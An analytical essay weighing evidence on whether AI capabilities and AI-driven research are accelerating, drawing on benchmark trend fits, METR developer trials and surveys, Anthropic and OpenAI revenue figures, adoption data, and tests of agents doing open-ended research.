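People who judge a trend by eye can see a bend wherever they expect one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more systematically, by fitting eight curves of score against time to each of four measures. The measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

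| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | It never changes |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | It changes once, and the level may jump |
| Broken line | A line with at most one bend | It changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount every year |
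| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The hyperbolic curve most closely matches a feedback loop with r above 1, which also leads to infinite growth at a finite date.

Flexible curves often fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated this until the data ran out. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. To check that the ranking didn't depend on a single model, Epoch AI also left out one observation at a time. It repeated the test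 with different selections of models, such as only record-setting models or only the main releases of three large developers.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Scores jumped once when reasoning models appeared, then rose two to three times as fast as they had for other models. For WeirdML, a single line predicted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

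The test does not rule out continuing acceleration. On any one measure, several of the curves with a rising pace also predicted well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Epoch AI also chose the reasoning split already knowing that reasoning models had been important, an advantage a real forecast would lack. In its original paper, METR had tested fewer curves on time horizons up to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than hyperbolic growth.

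### A new method or a feedback loop

The timing is the best reason to doubt that a feedback loop caused the acceleration. Progress sped up in 2024, but in a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks with AI than without it. If AI helped researchers as little as it helped these developers, it could hardly have doubled the pace of research. Meanwhile, AI developers had changed their methods a great deal within a few months, using much more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning, and spending more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes, but people could have made all of them without help from AI.

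The kinds of tasks that improved fastest also suggest that a new method, reinforcement learning, caused the acceleration. It works best when a program can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in those fields. If AI had sped up research in general, other abilities should have improved faster too. This is weaker evidence than the timing, since companies might have used the extra research to improve programming first.

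A new method explains a jump more easily than two years of faster progress. Developers can increase the compute for reinforcement learning many times over while it is a small part of the training budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Progress should then slow down unless something else makes up the difference. The ECI had shown no such slowdown by September 2026. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or more chips, further inventions or AI's own contribution to research had begun to replace its contribution. The public series can't distinguish between these explanations. A feedback loop of constant strength below the threshold would also produce a steady line.

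The public scores from 2026 can be interpreted in more than one way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate of progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

### Slower growth in papers, patents and older benchmarks

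Other measures of AI progress have grown much more slowly than either series, and over a much longer period. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents had doubled about every ten years for several decades, compared with every two years for computing power. Even the "AI winters", when funding and interest fell, don't stand out from the trend. To explain why computing grew five times as fast, they use a standard formula from economics:

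Y = B · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers, and B covers everything else. The exponents come from American research firms, where pay accounts for about 80% of the value added. With the same number of researchers, doubling the computing power raises output by only 15%, since 2^0.2 is 1.15. Doubling output takes five doublings of computing power, or ten years under Moore's law.

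Douglas and Verstyuk also built an index from 8,858 task-dataset combinations. It grew roughly exponentially, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years, which is slower than Moore's law. However, the index starts only in 2009, and its growth rate depends partly on its design, because it compounds the average percentage improvement on existing tests and counts new tests as progress. If researchers report similar percentage gains and add tests at a similar rate every year, the index grows exponentially regardless of how much those gains matter.

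This steady growth does not contradict Epoch AI's results. Douglas and Verstyuk collected their benchmark data in November 2024, soon after the first reasoning models appeared. They also found that patents and several benchmarks had grown faster in recent years, and they suggest that AI was getting a larger share of all computing power. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

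Their formula gives researchers much more weight than computers. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%. If AI systems could do researchers' work, L could grow as fast as computing power, and output would then double every two years instead of every ten, even if the AI systems didn't improve. Douglas and Verstyuk don't estimate this effect but say researchers need to understand it.

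### What the scores leave out

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, and require no knowledge of a project's history. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the overall quality of their work instead of relying on automatic checks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample. Outside software, METR had to use less reliable data but found similar exponential trends.

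Horizons are much shorter on real tasks inside AI companies. Naam calculates that models reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, because both estimates would double equally often. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. That period is too short to establish a long-term rate, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

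Benchmarks also contain few tasks that require judgement. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as it is when researchers choose a new direction. A feedback loop could run without people only if AI made such choices well, so rapid gains on programming tests may overstate how close such a loop is.

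## Revenue, adoption and productivity in the economy

People and firms pay for AI because they expect it to be worth the price, so economic data reflect its usefulness more directly than test scores do. AI companies' revenue has grown many times faster than Moore's law. The numbers of people and firms using AI have recently grown at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Effects on profits and productivity are much harder to find.

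### What AI companies earn

The best figures come from the prospectus Anthropic had to publish before its stock market listing in November 2026. American rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, but the most recent quarters are usually unaudited. Anthropic warns on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information may change and that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy.

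Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*), so it grew 9.4-fold in one year and 11.9-fold in the next. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the latest results from an amended filing, and Fortune (2026) gives the figure for the second quarter of 2025. The figures for the first and last quarters of that year are calculated by subtraction.

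| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | about 110% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about 80% |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | about 45% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 135% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

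Moore's law is equivalent to growth of 9% a quarter. Even in its slowest quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew about five times as fast. But its growth rate fell throughout 2025, jumped in early 2026 and then fell again. At the latest rate, revenue doubles every 5.4 months, compared with every 2.3 months at the previous quarter's rate.

The slowdown has several possible causes. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were impressive, and he expects growth to pick up. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand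 for Anthropic's coding tool and other products is close to saturation.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from the press. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the US$10 billion figure to an unnamed person. That is almost three times the revenue of a year earlier. OpenAI declined to comment.

Reports of annualised revenue, which usually multiply a recent month's sales by 12, are less reliable. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's figure at nearly $70 billion, but *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors that month it was about $50 billion. The lower figure fits the quarterly total of $10 billion better. At $70 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving only $4.2 billion for July and August together. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue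 Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), in EconoTimes, reports no growth in the following two months. If that is right, OpenAI briefly grew more slowly than Moore's law, which would have added 6% over those two months.

The two companies' revenue totals are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80. The difference affects growth rates less than totals, unless the proportion of sales through cloud companies changes.

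### When the total speeds up but its parts do not

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. In spring 2026, he estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026, which looks like clear acceleration.

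Much of it, however, could come from changes in the companies' relative sizes. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts with $90 in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue rises 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. The combined growth rate rises because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

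Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic would keep up its tenfold growth once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026 both companies grew by just under 50%, or a little under fivefold a year, which is close to Todd's figure for 2025 and well below the eightfold rate of early 2026. One quarter is too little data to answer the question, especially since Anthropic's growth had dipped and recovered before, but the revenue data no longer show the acceleration that Todd saw in the spring.

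### Price and value

Customers can get much more from AI than they pay for it. If several companies offer similar models, competition pushes prices down towards costs, however valuable the models are. Todd thinks prices are more likely to be below value than above it, mainly because of competition from open models. A lawyer who saves $500 of work a month with a $20 subscription adds only $20 to AI companies' revenue. Most users add nothing, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it.

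But spending can also exceed value. A firm might buy 1,000 subscriptions because its rivals did, even if only 50 employees end up using them. Investors also cover some of the costs. In the third quarter, OpenAI's operating costs were about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Some of that money went into developing future models, but customers might buy less if prices had to cover all of it. Revenue can therefore overstate or understate usefulness.

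Revenue growth is a good guide to growth in usefulness only if the ratio of value to price stays the same. Suppose a company cuts its price to a tenth and customers use the product five times as much. Revenue halves, although customers are better off. Revenue can also rise without customers being better off, when a company raises its price or enthusiasm brings in customers who later leave.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The company's revenue over the latest 12 months was about 13 times that of the previous 12 months. If both figures cover similar customers, older customers account for about two thirds of current revenue, and new ones for the rest. Firms that greatly increase their spending after a year of use probably find the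 product worth paying for, so trial use is unlikely to explain most of the growth.

That evidence comes from a fairly narrow group, though. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers have no long-term contract. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, most of the revenue comes from businesses that pay per token, so their spending can fall as quickly as it rose.

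Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that consumer surplus, the benefit to users beyond what they pay, was about $97 billion in the United States in 2024. Anthropic's worldwide revenue that year was less than 0.5% of that amount. The estimate supports Todd's view that value exceeds price, but it relies on answers to a hypothetical question, and it covers only one year, so it gives no growth rate to compare with Moore's law.

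### How many people and firms use AI

The 8.5% figure implies that ChatGPT had nearly 1.2 billion weekly users in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had announced 800 million in October 2025, so the number grew by a factor of just under 1.5 in about a year. That is close to the yearly factor of 1.41 in Moore's law, but slower than between February and October 2025, when the number doubled. The slowdown is weak evidence about the technology, because a service with more than a billion users is running out of people to reach, and the count treats someone who sends one message a week the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

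The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025, it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from just under 4% in the autumn of 2023 to about 10% two years later, or about 1.6-fold a year. The Bureau then began asking about using AI in any business function, including tasks such as marketing and bookkeeping, and 18% said yes. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to almost double in a few months because of the change in wording. On the new question alone, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or 1.35-fold a year, which is slightly slower than Moore's law.

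The share of firms using AI also cannot keep doubling, because two doublings from 22% would include nearly every firm. A firm that uses AI to write one advertisement counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Anthropic's revenue could therefore grow 13-fold in a year while the number of firms using AI rose by about a third, because the heaviest users spent far more.

Large firms have moved faster, but most firms do not report an effect on profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit was 37%, no higher than a year earlier. This measure is close to the test that Yarrow proposed, and the result supports the objection that a vendor's revenue does not show that its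 customers profit. Still, a firm counts once whether AI raises its profit by 1% or by 10%, so the total effect could have grown even though the share did not. Competition can also lead firms to pass the gains on to their own customers as lower prices.

The table compares these growth rates.

| Measure | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Since 1975 | 1.41 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 12 months to September 2026 | about 13 |
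| Anthropic's revenue | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.6 |
| OpenAI's revenue | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | almost 3 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | about 1.5 |
| Large firms expanding their use of agents | 2025 to 2026 | 1.5 |
| US firms using AI, new question | Eight months to mid-2026 | 1.35 |
| Firms reporting any effect on profit | 2025 to 2026 | no increase |

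### Why productivity figures respond slowly

Productivity, the amount an economy produces per hour of work, would be a better measure than any of these if we could isolate AI's effect on it, but AI is still small compared with the whole economy. The combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic comes to $108 billion a year when annualised, about $89 billion more than a year earlier. If all their customers were American and produced an extra $3 for every $1 they spent, that $89 billion increase would add about 0.9% to an economy of more than $30 trillion. Many of the customers are abroad, and productivity growth often varies by that much from year to year for other reasons.

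Firms also need time to change how they work. In 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay partly to existing factories, which were built around a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

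The productivity gains from Moore's law were similarly delayed. In 1987, after more than two decades of exponential progress in chips, the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s, so the productivity figures of the 1980s were a poor guide to how fast chips were improving.

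Productivity statistics could lag AI progress by years. If firms take three years to make full use of a new model, the productivity figures for 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2023. If AI began to improve twice as fast in 2026, the change would not show up until about 2029. A constant delay does not alter a steady growth rate, but it postpones any sign of acceleration. A fast takeoff that lasted only months could therefore be over before any of it appeared in the statistics.

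Adopting AI can make productivity look worse at first. Employees produce less of what the firm sells while they learn to use AI and rewrite procedures. The benefits come later, and statisticians rarely count the new procedures as an investment.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) uses the theory of economic growth to derive tests of whether rapid progress in computing is about to make the whole economy accelerate. The answer depends on how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace other inputs such as human labour.

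Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, e. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computers, firms raise the ratio of computers to labour by e percent. In a simple economy with only these two inputs and competitive markets,

income of computers / income of labour = b × (K/L)^((e − 1)/e)

where K is the amount of information capital, L is the amount of labour and b is a constant. If K grows at the pace of Moore's law for ten years while L stays the same, K/L rises 32-fold. With e at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, and the income of computers doubles relative to that of labour. With e at 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, and it falls by more than half. Computers become so plentiful in the second case that each one adds little, and labour is the scarce input.

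This matters for growth because an input's contribution is roughly its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. If computers earn 5% of all income and their quantity grows by 41% a year, they add about two percentage points to annual economic growth. If e is 1, their share stays at 5% and they add the same two points every year. If e is 1.25, their share reaches 9.5% after ten years and they add nearly four points. Their contribution keeps rising as their share grows, and a richer economy can also buy more computers. If e is below 1, their contribution shrinks even if Moore's law continues.

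If a singularity is approaching, productivity growth should therefore speed up. Capital should also receive a growing share of income, and information capital should make up a growing share of all capital. Wages should rise faster because each worker has more capital to work with, even though labour's share of income falls. Nordhaus also examined demand, because information goods can raise overall growth only if spending shifts towards them as they become cheaper.

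Most of the tests counted against a singularity, and Nordhaus concluded that one was not near. Productivity growth had slowed rather than accelerated. The shares of capital and of information capital had risen, as the theory requires, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

His data end before ChatGPT, and investment has changed enormously since. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic alone had committed about $895 billion to future spending, nearly all of it on computing. So the share of information capital is the test most likely to give a different result now. But high investment reflects what companies expect to earn, and the test requires computers to keep their larger share of income after the boom ends. If computers turn out to be poor substitutes for labour, their returns and their share of income will both fall.

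The price of computing may offer an earlier sign. Todd reports that the price of renting a given amount of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. He argues that this price should approach the value of the work that one more chip can do. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could, he estimates, run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers. If AI could fully replace an office worker who earns $50 an hour, companies would bid far more than $2 an hour for such a chip, as long as chips were scarce. A lasting rise would suggest that computers were becoming good substitutes for labour, but Todd thinks it is too early to tell whether the rise will last or reflects a temporary shortage.

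### Why sales can boom without a feedback loop

Revenue can grow rapidly even if AI contributes nothing to AI research. Suppose a company develops a useful model and never improves it. Ten firms buy it in the first year, a hundred in the second and a thousand in the third. Revenue grows tenfold a year only because more firms have heard of the model and learned to use it. Rapid growth is also easy from a small base, as in Yarrow's sandwich example, and Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023.

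A better model can have the same effect if it becomes good enough for firms to trust it to write software. Anthropic's boom came largely from programming tools, so it could have started this way. The boom alone is weak evidence of a feedback loop, because people could have made the necessary improvements to the model without AI's help.

Revenue does contribute to a feedback loop by paying for more chips and researchers, as Todd points out. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its planned spending. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. At the pace of Moore's law, it would take more than three years to reach even $200 billion, compared with about nine months at the latest quarterly growth rate.

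Zvi reads the prospectus as a plan to create a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who expect such a loop may pay for computing power years before it exists, so high spending on AI can reflect belief in a future loop rather than the effects of a present one.

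## Experiments and field data on how much AI speeds up software and research work

A feedback loop requires AI to be useful for building better AI. Most of the outside evidence on this comes from software developers, because much of AI research is writing and testing code, and because developers' work leaves detailed records.

People use "uplift" for three quantities that can differ greatly. Suppose an AI researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI lets her write it five times as fast. The task speed-up is 5. She saves eight hours, so the same work takes 32 hours and her productivity rises by a factor of 1.25. If her experiments have to wait for chips, the pace of AI progress may rise by much less than 25%.

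### METR's trials with developers

Early experiments mostly found that AI made programmers faster, but many used artificial exercises. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran on real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own mature open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tools dated from February to June 2025.

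The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) notes that they nevertheless believed AI had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, since the tools have changed so much. The gap between perceived and measured speedup still matters, because many recent estimates come from asking people how much AI helps them.

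METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks on 143 projects. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are task speed-ups of 1.22 and 1.04 times, and both intervals include zero effect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged from the first trial, but in that trial developers took 19% more time with AI, not less.

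The second trial probably underestimates the speed-up because the most enthusiastic AI users didn't take part. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand.

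For example, suppose a developer has nine five-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 65 hours to about 45, a speed-up of 1.44. If he leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.04.

Some developers also could not tell METR how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement, but concludes in its February 2026 progress report that newer models do cause "material acceleration".

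An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It used assumptions chosen to favour large effects and raised the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20%, which is still far below what many users report. The reanalysis can't rule out a larger effect, because the correction relies on guesses about how people and tasks that the trial never observed would have behaved.

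### What workers say they gain

Surveys do not need a control group. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

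AI can raise the speed of people's work more than its value because people take on different tasks when AI makes them faster to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of her week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so by that measure she works 3.9 times as fast. But if the website adds little to her research, the value of her work has barely changed.

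Even the answers about value may be too high. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and those who replied may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of these respondents and is confident that both overstated the change.

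The survey also asked about other years. Respondents estimated that the value of their work was 1.3 times what it would have been without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown, though the trial involved different people.

If the answers are right, the multiplier rose by a factor of 1.54 in a year, slightly faster than Moore's law, and respondents expect it to rise by a factor of only 1.25 in the next. If usefulness means only the value that AI adds, it grew from 0.3 to 1 times the value of unaided work, a factor of 3.3, and the respondents' forecast implies that growth will slow to a factor of 1.5.

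METR (2026) also used records of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to estimate how much time it saved seven members of METR's technical staff in January 2026. The tool sped up the tasks they used it for by an estimated factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift, because a person who saves 90% of the time on some tasks does not produce ten times as much value overall.

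### A company that tried to double its output

Company records show how developers work over longer periods than a trial can cover. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging into the main program.

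Developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, and used coworkers' output in the same month to adjust for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give increases of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate AI's effect because the benefit grows with use.

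A target gives people a reason to inflate the number their managers count, for instance by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, the company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit its use, so He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

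Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference might help explain why METR's first group, who worked on mature projects, benefited so little.

Reviewers struggled to keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure can miss bugs and hard-to-maintain code. *Vibe Coding* cites less reassuring data from the software analytics company Faros AI. Among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output by May 2026.

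The extra output also required far more use of AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If output rises as a power of spending, the exponent is about 0.18, somewhat higher than the 0.1 implied by Naam's figures on OpenAI's tokens and experiments. The spending was small compared with a developer's salary, so it could still be worthwhile despite the low exponent.

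### From code to finished software

Writing more code does not produce proportionally more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

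The table gives output as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. Autocomplete suggests code as someone types, while agents write and edit code themselves. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Stage of production | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
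| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The autocomplete figures are from 2022 and the agent figures are from 2025. The last column sums effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated on partly different groups of developers, so it does not describe any one group. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, perhaps just as they were getting busier. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two non-AI tools. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did.

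They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, an A-fold increase in the output of one stage raises the output of the next by a factor of

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

if people put in the same effort. A 3.3-fold increase in code then raises the number of files changed by a factor of about 1.55, close to the observed 1.5. Even unlimited code would raise it only 1.59-fold, because people still have to decide what the code should do and fit it together. After five such steps, the original 3.3-fold increase has shrunk to about 1.09 at the release stage. Agents do better than this formula predicts because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. If future models take over reviewing and releasing too, more of the gain should reach the finished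 product.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

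The fall from commits to releases is more relevant to a feedback loop than the lack of downloads, because an AI company's research doesn't depend on customers finding its apps. The research equivalent of a release is a change that makes the next model better, and someone still has to choose that change, test it and combine it with others. But releases in public projects are an imperfect guide, since companies also build software they never release, and a release can come months after the code is written.

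A feedback loop also requires better models to help more than earlier ones did. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the tool's effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose underlying model did not change, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues therefore credit better models more than practice. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with use, but it could not separate the effect of practice from that of new models, because the company it studied increased its use of AI steeply as new models were released.

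### Research tasks with and without a fixed score

Writing code is only part of AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole project. It gave them the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personality traits of language models, the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results.

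They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The failures came from poor judgement. The agents began with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When an AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

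Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to work without a researcher to correct them, so the test probably understates how much the same models can help people. The test is better evidence about whether a feedback loop could run without people.

Agents do much better when a computer can score their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up doubled about every 2.7 months, but it applies to the code and not to research as a whole. The starting code must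 have been very inefficient to allow a 52-fold speed-up, and engineers have probably put much more work into the code for a company's largest training runs.

Anthropic also gave agents the problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. Those 800 hours are roughly ten times what the researchers spent, if each worked 40 hours. People chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

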